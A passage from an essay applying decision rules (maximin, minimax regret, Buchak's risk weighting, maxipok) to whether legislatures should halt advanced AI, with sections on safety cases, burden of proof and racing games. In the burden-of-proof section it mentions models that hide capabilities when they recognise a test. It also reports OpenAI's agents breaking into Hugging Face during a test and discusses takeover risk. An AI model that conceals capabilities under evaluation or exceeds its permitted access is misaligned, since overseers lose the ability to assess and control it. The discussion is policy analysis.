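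The same arithmetic can count against caution. A one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone alive amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths, and at the current death rate, that many people die in a little over an hour. If superintelligence would end nearly all deaths, as Bostrom's model supposes, then postponing it by two hours would lead to more expected deaths than taking that risk. A supporter of a halt can avoid this conclusion by counting future generations, but then she is relying on the large numbers that worried Häggström.

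Vast stakes also give weight to disasters that AI might prevent. In the earlier table with a separate catastrophe, one that only advanced AI could stop, the halt had the higher expected utility when 70p was greater than 10 + 80q, where q is the probability of that catastrophe. With extinction at −1,000, the condition becomes

1,070p > 10 + 1,080q.

The 10 points that the halt gives up now barely affect the result. The choice depends on whether p exceeds q by about one percentage point, and if extinction scored even lower, a tiny difference would be enough. An expected-utility chooser who thinks extinction is almost infinitely bad has to ask whether advanced AI is more likely to cause extinction or to prevent it. Improbable disasters are nearly as troublesome for her as for a supporter of leximin, although she can compare their probabilities.

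In a 2009 article about climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman gave a more systematic reason to take extreme outcomes seriously. If scientists knew exactly how much a system varies, the probability of extreme outcomes might shrink so fast that they could ignore those outcomes. With little data, they have to allow for the possibility that the system varies a lot, which makes extreme outcomes more likely. Statisticians say that a probability distribution like this has a *fat tail*.

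The expected loss depends on how quickly probability falls as losses grow. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing 10 points, and each loss ten times larger is a hundred times less likely. These losses add 1, 0.1 and 0.01 to the expected loss, so the largest ones hardly count. If each tenfold larger loss is only five times less likely, they add 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the total grows without limit. Weitzman showed that, under standard economic assumptions about how much people dread a collapse in their standard of living, a fat tail can make the expected loss infinite. He accepted that capping the possible loss would remove the infinity, but the answer would then depend heavily on the cap.

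This makes ignorance a reason for caution without abandoning expected utility. Data on AI systems more capable than people are even scarcer than data on extreme warming, so the tail should be at least as fat. But if nothing is worse than extinction, the expected loss can't exceed the loss from extinction, and Weitzman's limit becomes the value the chooser assigns to extinction. His argument also gives less weight to pleasant surprises because it assumes, as most economists do, that extra wealth matters less to people who have more.

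### Where the two rules part over AI

If extinction has a utility of 0, maximin and expected utility give different verdicts for anyone who accepts the median estimate from either recent survey of researchers. If its utility is −1,000, the verdicts differ only for someone who puts p below about 1%. Many people who say they reason from the worst case about AI may think extinction is far worse than the running example suggests. If so, they don't need maximin, and they can answer Harsanyi's criticism by saying how bad they think extinction is.

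The rules also disagree about when to end a halt. Suppose years of research reduced p from 10% to 0.01%. An expected-utility chooser who assigns extinction a utility of −1,000 would let developers start again, since 0.01% is far below the 0.9% threshold. A leximin chooser would not, because no test can bring p to exactly zero. The halt would then become a permanent ban, which leximin ranks below a conditional halt.

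A supporter of leximin can avoid this by ignoring any threat less likely than, say, one in a thousand. In the two-state example, that cut-off gives the same verdict as expected utility with extinction at about −10,000, so choosing it amounts to judging how bad extinction is. The two methods still respond differently to the losses from a halt. If the delay meant losing 20 points instead of 10, the expected-utility chooser would accept a risk of about 0.2% instead of 0.1%. The cut-off would not change, and patients waiting for a cure could reasonably ask why their losses made no difference to it.

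## Rules between maximin and expected utility

Decision theorists have proposed several rules that fall between leximin, which would have a legislature halt AI development over a one-in-a-million danger, and expected utility, which would have it risk everyone's lives based on an estimate of p that nobody can defend. All of these rules keep some of maximin's emphasis on bad outcomes, but they require different information and can lead to different decisions.

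### Minimax regret

L. J. Savage, whose view of probability Friedman followed, also devised a rule that needs no probabilities. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, trace it to his 1951 review of a book by Wald, in which he criticized maximin for considering only the worst cases. Savage's rule starts from *regret*, which measures how much better the chooser could have done if she had known the true state:

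regret = best score that any option has in the state − score of the chosen option in the state.

*Minimax regret* selects the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret if building is safe | Regret if building is unsafe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Conditional halt | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Permanent ban | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The halt wins easily. The rule also ranks it above the ban without a tie-break, because the 40 points a ban might waste count against the ban. Dominitz and Manski like the rule because an option's largest regret is the furthest it could leave the chooser from the best choice.

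Minimax regret also avoids some of maximin's sillier recommendations. In Sunstein's regulator example, maximin favors banning the new technology. But the regulator's maximum regret is $2 billion a year if she bans it and only $10 million if she allows it, so minimax regret favors allowing it.

But the rule still requires the New Yorker with the job offer in Chicago to stay at home, however safe the airline is, because he would regret flying if the plane crashed far more than he would regret keeping a dull job. When there are only two options and two states, the rule picks the cautious option whenever its advantage in the bad state is larger than its disadvantage in the good one. An expected-utility chooser who put p at 50% would do the same. Someone who avoids probabilities because she has no idea what p is therefore acts as if it were 50%.

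Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, objects that minimax regret compares options only by their largest regret. This makes the rule depend heavily on which states are listed. In the earlier table with a separate catastrophe that only advanced AI could stop, halting has a regret of 90 in that state. The largest regret for proceeding is 60, so minimax regret, like leximin, favors proceeding however unlikely the separate catastrophe is.

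The ranking also depends on which options are listed. Suppose delay is so costly that the halt scores only 61 if building is safe. Its largest regret is then 39, still lower than proceeding's 60. Now suppose developers could also launch a crash program, worth 125 if building is safe, because the benefits would come so much sooner, and 0 if it isn't. The halt's largest regret rises to 64 while proceeding's stays at 60, so proceeding now ranks above the halt, even though there is no new information about either option.

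### The worst case over a range of probabilities

Officials who can't name a single figure for p may still be able to name a range. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a formal foundation to a rule for this case. The chooser works out the expected utility of each option at every probability in the range, takes the lowest, and picks the option whose lowest figure is highest:

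value of an option = its lowest expected utility for any p in the range.

The rule explains the choices Ellsberg observed with his two urns. A person who wins $10 for drawing red expects $5.10 from the urn with 51 red balls and 49 white ones. She might expect nothing from the urn with unknown proportions, because it might hold no red balls. If white wins instead, she expects $4.90 from the first urn and, again, possibly nothing from the second. Preferring the first urn both times is therefore consistent with the rule.

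In the running example, a higher p lowers the expected utility of both proceeding and halting, so each option's lowest expected utility is always at the top of the range for p.

| What officials know about p | Proceed, at worst | Conditional halt, at worst | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0.02% and 0.05% | 99.95 | 89.99 | Proceed |
| Between 1% and 10% | 90 | 87 | Proceed |
| Between 5% and 30% | 70 | 81 | Halt |
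| Nothing | 0 | 60 | Halt |

The rule is the same as expected utility when the range is a single point, and the same as maximin when officials know nothing about the probabilities. The first row uses figures from Sunstein, who thinks there is some force to the objection that a regulator is too risk-averse if she follows maximin even when she knows that every plausible probability is tiny. Under the range rule she would not halt. Remote disasters are also a much smaller problem for this rule than for maximin. If p lies between 5% and 30% and the separate catastrophe has a probability of at most 2%, halting guarantees an expected utility of about 79 and proceeding guarantees about 70.

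The result then depends on who sets the top of the range. Dominitz and Manski's work on missing data helps explain the difficulty. Manski's *law of decreasing credibility* holds that the stronger the assumptions behind a conclusion, the less credible it is. For its newest survey, AI Impacts got answers from about 8% of the researchers it contacted, and their mean estimate was 18.3%. If we assume nothing about the other 92%, the mean for the whole group could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 93.5%. If we assume that their mean is the same as the respondents', the mean for the whole group is 18.3%, but we have no evidence for that assumption. A weaker assumption, that their mean is within ten points of the respondents', gives a range of about 9% to 27.5%. With that range, the halt guarantees about 82 and proceeding guarantees 72.5.

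These ranges describe what researchers believe, and p itself could lie outside them. They show that a narrow range usually rests on an assumption someone can dispute, and that a range wide enough to be beyond dispute reduces the rule to maximin.

A common variant takes a weighted average of each option's highest and lowest expected utility, giving the lowest more weight the more pessimistic the chooser is. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed this kind of averaging in the early 1950s. Sunstein offers a reason for it when he urges regulators to consider best cases as well as worst ones, since new technologies may promise "miracles". With p between 5% and 30%, proceeding has an expected utility between 70 and 95, and the halt between 81 and 88.5. If both ends count equally, the halt scores 84.75 and proceeding scores 82.5. Proceeding scores higher once the worst case gets less than about 37%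 of the weight.

In this table, though, the variant is just expected utility with p set somewhere in the range. Equal weights amount to setting p at 17.5%, and the original rule to setting it at 30%. A legislator who couldn't say where in the range p lies now has to say how pessimistic to be, which may be no easier.

### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

Buchak accepts that a chooser can have definite probabilities but denies that they settle how much each outcome should matter to her. She describes someone choosing between music school and law school. To this person, a successful career is worth 10 in music and 1 in law, and failure at either is worth 0. The chance of success is 10% in music and 99% in law, so expected utility favors music by 1 to 0.99. Buchak thinks a reasonable person might still choose law, because she has only one life and would rather be almost sure of something good.

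Buchak's rule builds an option's value from the bottom up. The chooser starts with the worst outcome, which she is sure to do at least as well as, and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. With two outcomes, this gives

value = worst + r(probability of the better outcome) × (better − worst).

If r(p) = p, the rule is expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements that come in only some cases count for less than they do under expected utility. Law school is then worth 0.99² × 1, or about 0.98, and music school is worth 0.1² × 10, or 0.1. A career in music would have to be worth about 98 for this person to choose it.

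Suppose the probability of AI catastrophe is 10% and the chooser uses r(p) = p². The values are

proceed: 0 + 0.9² × 100 = 81

halt: 60 + 0.9² × 30 = 84.3.

Under Buchak's rule, this chooser halts, although expected utility favors proceeding by 90 to 87. The probability of catastrophe at which the chooser switches from proceeding to halting falls from about 14% under expected utility to about 7%. Buchak's rule still takes account of what halting gives up, and if p were 5%, the chooser would proceed, by about 90 to 87 in risk-weighted terms.

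Buchak thinks many, but not all, attitudes to risk are reasonable. She suggests a rough limit, which she admits is speculative, of giving the worse half of the possible outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half. In the running example, someone at that limit would halt when p is above about 6%. She considers maximin unreasonable because it puts all the weight on the worst outcome and so gives no value to the chance of something better.

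**Choosing for other people.** If reasonable people differ in how much risk they would take, a government needs to know whose attitude to use. Under Buchak's *Risk Principle*, it should use the person's own attitude if it knows it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Buchak argues that someone who never agreed to a risk has a grievance when things go wrong if a reasonable person might have refused it, but nobody can object that a risk was too great if even the most cautious reasonable person would accept it.

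Buchak gives the example of a carpool driver who finds that the seat belts in the back are broken. The driver needs her passengers' permission to drive them without working belts, but not to make them late by stopping to fix the belts, even if they would all rather have gone without. Buchak admits that decision theory doesn't explain why caution should be the default, and bases her argument on our ordinary practice.

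In her climate example, emissions limits cut the chance of a six-degree rise in temperature from 5% to 1%, but lower the value of the world without such a rise from 500 to 0. Future people, for whom the rise would score −10,000, would reject the limits if they maximized expected utility, but would want them if their caution were close to the maximum she allows. We can't ask future people how cautious they are, so she thinks we should assume they are that cautious. They are at least as numerous as we are and have more to lose, so she concludes that present people's taste for risk can't outweigh future people's caution.

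The argument applies only partly to AI. People who might live under machines they can't control resemble Buchak's future generations, and so do today's small children, whose attitudes to risk nobody knows yet. But if AI caused extinction, there would be no later generations to complain. Delaying AI can also do more harm than delaying a journey. A patient who dies during a halt dies because of other people's caution, and he would not accept that his complaint counts for less than a passenger's.

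That patient can also tell the government how much risk he would take, and under the Risk Principle, the government should respect his answer. Buchak leaves open what a group should do when wonderful outcomes would go to present people who are known to like risk and terrible ones to future people, as may be the case with advanced AI.

Buchak separates the value of an outcome from the chooser's attitude to risk, but the scores in the running example are based on which gambles the chooser would accept, so they already include some caution. Suppose the chooser uses r(p) = p² and would accept at most a 40% risk of extinction to get AI that goes well. By Buchak's measure, the world without advanced AI is then worth 0.6² × 100, or 36, instead of 60, and AI that goes well after a delay is worth 81 instead of 90. With p at 10%, the halt is worth about 72 and proceeding 81, so the chooser should proceed.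 The earlier result holds only if 60 and 90 measure how good the outcomes are apart from any gamble, which is hard to find out.

### Pessimism and caution

The range rule and Buchak's rule can both lead to a halt when p might be 10%, but for different reasons. Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two attitudes that worst-case arguments tend to treat as one. *Ambiguity aversion* is pessimism about unknown probabilities, so a person who can't settle on a figure decides as if the odds were bad. *Risk avoidance* is caution about outcomes, which a person can have even when she knows the odds exactly.

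The two rules can respond differently to new evidence. Suppose officials start with a range of 5% to 30% for p and halt under the range rule. Researchers then establish that p is exactly 10%. With no range left, the rule reduces to expected utility, and the officials proceed because proceeding has an expected utility of 90 and halting has 87. Someone who used r(p) = p² would still halt, because her caution does not come from uncertainty about p.

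Buchak argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for both Rawls's difference principle and the precautionary principle, because it identifies the facts that should matter morally to supporters of those principles. This seems right for much of the worry about AI, since most people who object to a 10% chance of extinction wouldn't be reassured to hear that the figure was accurate. Risk avoidance fits less well with Gardiner's core principle, which applies only when probabilities are unreliable.

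A legislature could adopt both attitudes, and that may be the right choice, but it should know that it would be applying two safety margins. If p lies between 1% and 10%, the legislature would proceed under the range rule alone. If it took the top of that range and also weighted the outcomes with r(p) = p², it would halt, because halting would score 84.3 and proceeding 81.

### A floor with average utility above it

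Rawls and Harsanyi both argued from what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer 1992) reports 98 experiments on this question with students at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw.

The students worked in groups of five and studied four principles for distributing income:

1. Make the lowest income as high as possible, which is close to Rawls's difference principle.
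2. Make the average income as high as possible, which stands in for Harsanyi's view.
3. Make the average as high as possible after guaranteeing everyone a minimum, or *floor*.
4. Make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the richest and the poorest.

In the basic version, the students first had to pass a test on the principles. Each then made four practice choices, drew a slip that randomly assigned him to an income class, and earned $1 for every $10,000 of income. The group next discussed the principles, typically for about 25 minutes, and voted by secret ballot. If everyone agreed on a principle, the experimenters picked an income distribution that fitted it and gave each student a random place in it. Otherwise, they picked a distribution at random.

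Of the 83 groups that had to be unanimous, 76 succeeded. The seven failures were all in Warsaw, where the experimenters mistakenly ended the discussion after five minutes. Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, only one chose Rawls's, which maximizes the lowest income. Ten chose to maximize the average, and about three-quarters chose a floor with no ceiling. Almost nobody chose Rawls's principle even in versions where the experimenters tried to make the worst outcomes more vivid, by lowering the lowest incomes or by giving students a $40 credit and letting them lose part of it.

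The philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote, had already suggested a reason. People insure their houses because losing everything would be a calamity, but wanting insurance against calamity is different from wanting the worst outcome to be as good as possible. One student liked the floor because "you're not going to walk away empty".

Sunstein thinks the same approach is plausible for precautions. The chooser sets a floor F, discards every option that could end below it, and takes the best of the rest by expected utility:

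highest expected utility, among options whose worst outcome is at least F.

In the running example, any floor above 0 and up to 60 rules out proceeding, and the halt then beats the ban. With these three options, the rule gives the same verdict as leximin, but the two can differ when there is an intermediate option. Suppose developers could build under strict supervision, scoring 97 if building is safe and 40 if it isn't, because the damage would be severe but people would recover. Maximin still selects the halt, whose worst score is 60. With a floor of 30, both the halt and supervised building qualify, and if p is 10%, supervised building has the higher expected score, about 91 to 87.

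Someone has to choose the floor, and the experiments suggest people won't agree on it. At the three North American universities, the average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year, just above the poverty line. In Warsaw it was about $19,700. No option in the table would meet a floor above 60. If the separate catastrophe were on the list, no option would meet any positive floor, since every option could then end in extinction.

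The experiments are also weak evidence about extinction, because the participants were students, the stakes were small sums of money, and the experimenters could guarantee any floor a group chose. Sunstein notes that research on people's intuitions may reveal little about what rationality requires. Still, the experiments count against a common claim for maximin, that people who don't know their own position will naturally choose by the worst case.

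### Maxipok and its critics

A chooser who can't guarantee an acceptable outcome can still make one as likely as possible. Bostrom's rule of thumb for this, *maxipok*, is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He meant it for people who want to do good impartially, including for future generations. His later case for building advanced AI soon counts only people now alive, so he can accept both without contradiction.

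The rule is

highest probability of no existential catastrophe.

In the running example, the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe is 1 − p for proceeding and 1 for the halt, so maxipok picks the halt for any p above zero. Unlike maximin, it uses probabilities, so it prefers the careful plan to the fast one in the earlier illustration of Peterson's proof. If the possible outcomes include a separate catastrophe that only AI could prevent, maxipok favors the halt whenever AI is more likely to cause extinction than to prevent it.

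The permanent ban is harder to classify. It also avoids extinction, but Bostrom counts the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe. If giving up advanced AI forever were such a loss, a ban would be a catastrophe whenever AI could have been safe.

The research organization Forethought has attacked the rule in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi. They divide the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it. Compared with a baseline b, an action x adds

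(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

The first part comes from making catastrophe less likely, and the second from making the future better or worse if people survive. Suppose p is 10% and proceeding is the baseline. Halting raises the probability of survival from 0.9 to 1, which adds 10 points, but it lowers the expected value of survival from 100 to 87, which subtracts 13. The total is −3, the same difference that expected utility gives, whereas maxipok counts only the gain of 10.

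To show that Maxipok can go wrong, they imagine that small terrorist groups could kill everyone with biological weapons, and that a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. The government would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future 5% worse at every later time. If the future is otherwise worth 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has a value of 95, but Maxipok recommends accepting it.

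Bostrom defends the rule by arguing that likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, because any civilization that does well enough will gradually approach the best path. Reducing the risk of catastrophe would then be almost the only way to do much good. MacAskill and Assadi reply that a permanent dictator could produce a future of nearly any quality, and that people who learn what is morally best might not care. They also consider the idea that value has an upper limit, which most futures in which humanity survives would come close to reaching. They find this idea intuitive, and would not themselves risk a 99.9% chance of extinction to improve on a world of a hundred billion happy, free people, but they don't think it is enough to defend the rule.

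They propose working instead on what gets locked in, meaning the values, institutions and distributions of power that could become effectively permanent this century. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short version of the argument, adds that people can influence whether and when this happens. Among other measures, they suggest an international agreement to delay artificial general intelligence so that people have more time to deliberate. Someone could therefore reject maxipok and still support a halt.

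In a discussion of *Against Maxipok* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argues that most bad lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would probably leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. Those lock-ins would count as existential catastrophes, so people following maxipok would already try to prevent them. This defends much of the rule, but it doesn't cover the example of the world government, where the loss is only 5%. The commenter also points out that the longer article replaces Bostrom's rule of thumb with a more exact principle. A rule of thumb can be useful despite a few counterexamples, but it would be risky to rely on one for a choice as unusual as whether to halt AI.

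### Which facts about AI favor which rule

| Rule | What officials must supply | When it halts in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | Scores | At any p |
| Worst case over a range | Scores and a range for p | When the top of the range is above about 14% |
| Risk-weighted utility, r(p) = p² | Scores, a figure for p and an attitude to risk | When p is above about 7% |
| Floor with average utility | Scores, a figure for p and a floor | At any p, with a floor above 0 and up to 60 |
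| Maxipok | A line between acceptable and catastrophic outcomes | At any p above zero |

Estimates of p differ widely, which favors the range rule over any rule that needs a single figure. If officials take the surveys seriously, the top of their range will be above 14%, since the researchers' mean is above 14% in both recent surveys, and so they would halt development. Unlike leximin, the rule also gives a condition for ending the halt, because developers could start again once tests brought the top of the range below 14%.

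If better evidence settled the figure, Buchak's rule would be easier to defend. She points out that attitudes to risk matter most when a choice is a single gamble with some outcomes far worse than the rest. Even a very cautious person should prefer a long series of coin flips that each pay $10 or nothing to a sure $4 each time, because her winnings will almost certainly average close to $5 a flip. A gamble on extinction can't be repeated, so its losses can't average out in this way.

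The floor rule's result depends on whether a halt would hold. If a secret laboratory could cause extinction during a halt, neither halting nor proceeding would meet any floor above 0, and the rule would give no basis for choosing between them. Maxipok would still rank the halt first as long as it made extinction less likely. Minimax regret is the most sensitive to disputes about which disasters to include.

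Maxipok is most plausible for someone who cares about all future generations and thinks that a halt would only postpone the benefits of AI. A delay of a few years then loses a tiny share of the future's value, so the second part of MacAskill and Assadi's formula is close to zero. It is no longer negligible if enforcing the halt does permanent damage. If the halt required a world authority that made every later century 5% worse, and it removed the whole danger, it would be worthwhile only when p was above 5%, which is also the lowest of the researchers' median estimates.

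## Turning the rule into policy

A legislature that has chosen a decision rule still has to write a law, and the running example leaves out much of what that law must cover. The law must specify who has to prove what before building can stop or start, and under what conditions a halt would end. It must also account for other countries, which may keep building regardless.

### The burden of proof

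Suppose the evidence places p somewhere between 5% and 30%, and the legislature wants a halt if p is above 1/7. Campaigners cannot prove that p is above 1/7, and developers cannot prove that it is below. Developers will therefore carry on if campaigners bear the burden of proof, and will have to stop if they bear it themselves, so whoever assigns the burden in effect makes the decision. Placing it on developers works like judging each option by the worst probability in the range, and placing it on campaigners works like assuming the best one.

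Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers, who he thinks should show convincingly before deployment that the risk is small. He imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane family would refuse. The head of an AI company doesn't know the odds, is gambling with eight billion lives, and hasn't asked for permission, so Häggström thinks the executive has a greater duty of restraint than the driver. But the company has far more to offer than five minutes, so the comparison can't settle how small the risk must be.

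Häggström doubts that developers can meet this burden with present methods. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter in use, and a model that recognizes a test may hide what it can do. Test results are therefore reassuring only if testers already trust the model. In 2023 OpenAI judged that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources, called for further research, and released the model. If Häggström is right about the tests, putting the burden on developers today amounts to a halt.

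Other dangerous industries use *safety cases*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. The company treats full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

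The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn gives the details in an article by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A colleague outside the training team writes a dissent, which the team must answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The veto lets the most worried reviewer decide, which is a cautious way to handle disagreement about p.

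OpenAI has therefore accepted part of what Häggström wants, since the developer must make its argument before continuing. But the reviewers work for the company, and *acceptably safe* has no agreed meaning for AI. The September guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, partly fills that gap by requiring a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before its release.

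### Conditions for lifting a halt

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 would lift its prohibition only with "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in".

Requiring consensus is close to judging by the worst probability in a range, because a consensus forms only when the pessimists agree. They are far from agreeing, since about a quarter of the researchers in the newest AI Impacts survey put the risk at 25% or more. A law would have to specify how broad the consensus must be and whose opinion counts. If it required nine in ten researchers to put the risk below 1/7, an official could at least check whether they did.

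Häggström doesn't demand unanimous consent, but wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters are well informed about it. The American midterms of November 2026 did not meet this standard. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that voters faced about 45 local measures on data centers and passed about 33 restrictive ones, but that their main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

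The Sanders–Casar bill has a simpler test, under which the ban would lift once a new federal department is running and has issued its rules. Until then, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, generally one trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Taken literally, this would also stop researchers from modifying large models to make them safer, and a decision to resume would need evidence from that research.

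OpenAI would attach conditions to successive levels of capability. It favors measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. To pass the first level, a developer would mainly have to show that it can still monitor its models. According to the Greek trade site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. If only the developer can check an exit condition, the burden of proof returns to everyone else.

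### How much risk each release may carry

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests that each person should name the highest probability of extinction they would accept for the sake of continued AI development. He calls this number the person's *Faust parameter*, and his own is 2%. As Häggström reports, Aaronson reasons that many other things threaten to wipe out humanity and that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth a 2% risk.

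A limit of 2% is much stricter than 1/7. In the running example, an expected-utility chooser has a switching probability of 2% if they score extinction at −430 instead of 0, since the halt then gives up 10 points to save 490.

Aaronson's figure covers AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying it to each new model, because a company that is allowed to take a 2% risk with one release could take it again with the next, and so could its competitors. If the risks are independent, they accumulate as in Taleb's argument about ruin, and the chance of survival is about 82% after 10 releases, 67% after 20 and 49% after 35, which is seven models from each of five companies. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, the risk per release would have to be about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. Present estimates differ so much that nobody could show that a model met that limit.

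Independence between releases is a strong assumption. All the danger might lie in one shared unknown, such as whether present training methods produce systems that turn against people once they are capable enough. In that case, 35 releases of equally capable models would carry little more risk than one, and each safe release would be good evidence about the next. But newer models are usually more capable, so the safe release of a weak model is little evidence about a strong one.

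A legislature that wants a Faust parameter should therefore set a limit for the total, and some authority would have to track that total across companies and countries. It would have to count tests as well as releases, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July 2026.

Some would set the total far below 2%. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They note that governments routinely require strict measures against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people, as in the nuclear industry.

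### A halt that sometimes fails

The running example stipulates that a halt holds. Suppose instead that when building is unsafe, the halt fails half the time because somebody builds anyway and everyone dies. The halt's score in the unsafe state drops from 60 to an average of 30, so its expected utility is 90 − 60p. It beats proceeding when

90 − 60p > 100 − 100p,

that is, when p is above 25%. In general, if the halt fails with probability f, the switching probability is 10 / (10 + 60(1 − f)).

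| Chance that the halt fails in the unsafe state | Halt's average score in that state | Switching probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 14% |
| 10% | 54 | 16% |
| 50% | 30 | 25% |
| 75% | 15 | 40% |
| 90% | 6 | 63% |

With a 50% failure rate, none of the medians or means from the two recent surveys of researchers is high enough to justify a halt, since the highest is 18.3%. Someone who scores extinction at −1,000 would still halt at any p above about 1.9%.

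As with the secret laboratory, maximin no longer separates the options, and leximin can still prefer the halt only because it sometimes works.

A country has even less reason to halt alone. Suppose its halt also fails half the time when building is safe, leaving it under a rival's power, an outcome scored earlier at 20. Halting is then worth 55 on average if building is safe and 30 if it is unsafe, and the switching probability is 60%. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. They think a US-China agreement without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before another country caught up.

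Their draft treaty is meant to make the halt hold everywhere. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip, outside monitored facilities; 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, because developers could use better methods to get around a limit on computing. Such monitoring can matter as much as new evidence about p, because cutting the failure rate from 50% to 10% lowers the switching probability from 25% to 16%.

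Enforcement has drawbacks, though. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo useful AI, expose sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think it would create fewer than the present course. If enforcement lowered the value of every outcome in which people survive under the halt by ten points, the switching probability would be about 31% even with a failure rate of 10%. A lightly enforced halt would then be the better policy, even though it would fail more often.

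### When self-interest favors a moratorium

Many critics say that no country will stop because each does better by racing, whatever the others do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to test this claim. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence.

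The model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each either races or pauses. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure taken from surveys of researchers. A safe win is worth 1. The loser's payoff depends on the *winner's advantage*, which runs from 0, where the loser gets as much as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe each state loses C, which can be larger than the value of winning.

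Whether a state does better by keeping a pause or breaking it depends on C, as a simplified case with two equal states shows. If the winner takes everything and both states pause, each has an even chance of a safe win later, which is worth 0.5. Breaking the pause brings a win unless catastrophe strikes, so it is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Keeping the pause is better when C is above about 2.3. If the loser gets 30% of the prize, keeping the pause is worth 0.65 and is better when C is above about 1.3.

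The pause can still collapse. If one state is already racing and the world faces the 15% risk anyway, the other gains nothing by holding back. Each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects a race. Roussel and colleagues call this situation *Trust*, and their full model has three others:

- In *Safe Harmony*, catastrophe is so costly that both states pause.
- In *Preemption*, both race because they fear losing more than they fear catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
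- In *Subversion*, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.

They find that a stable pause is easier to achieve when the winner's advantage is smaller, and when there is some uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all.

The argument shows that racing is not always in a state's interest, but governments act on the risk they believe in. A leader who put the risk at 1% instead of 15% would keep the pause in the simplified case only if C were above 49. President Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Roussel and colleagues think that concern about AI is rising but that there is little room for a moratorium now. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI that is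 based on the paper, adds that the model does not predict a pause and that problems of trust and verification might prevent one.

Racing also has dangers that the model leaves out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an American attempt to monopolize superintelligence could provoke China into a preventive war, and that success could empower a dictator at home. Suppose that even in the safe state, proceeding had a one-in-ten chance of such an outcome, scored at 20. Proceeding would then be worth 92 in that state, only two points more than a halt that holds, and the switching probability would fall to about 3%.

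### The argument from international law

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to act. They hold that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law that has expanded from the environment to threats to human existence. They also read human rights law, which protects the right to life, as obliging states to take active steps against such threats, even without proof of danger. They observe that existing rules don't address the problem. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires a safe way to switch certain systems off but does not directly address extinction.

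Their first step is the most contested. They concede that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal scope, and international tribunals have been cautious about it. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeals body declined to decide whether precaution had become customary law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend toward this.

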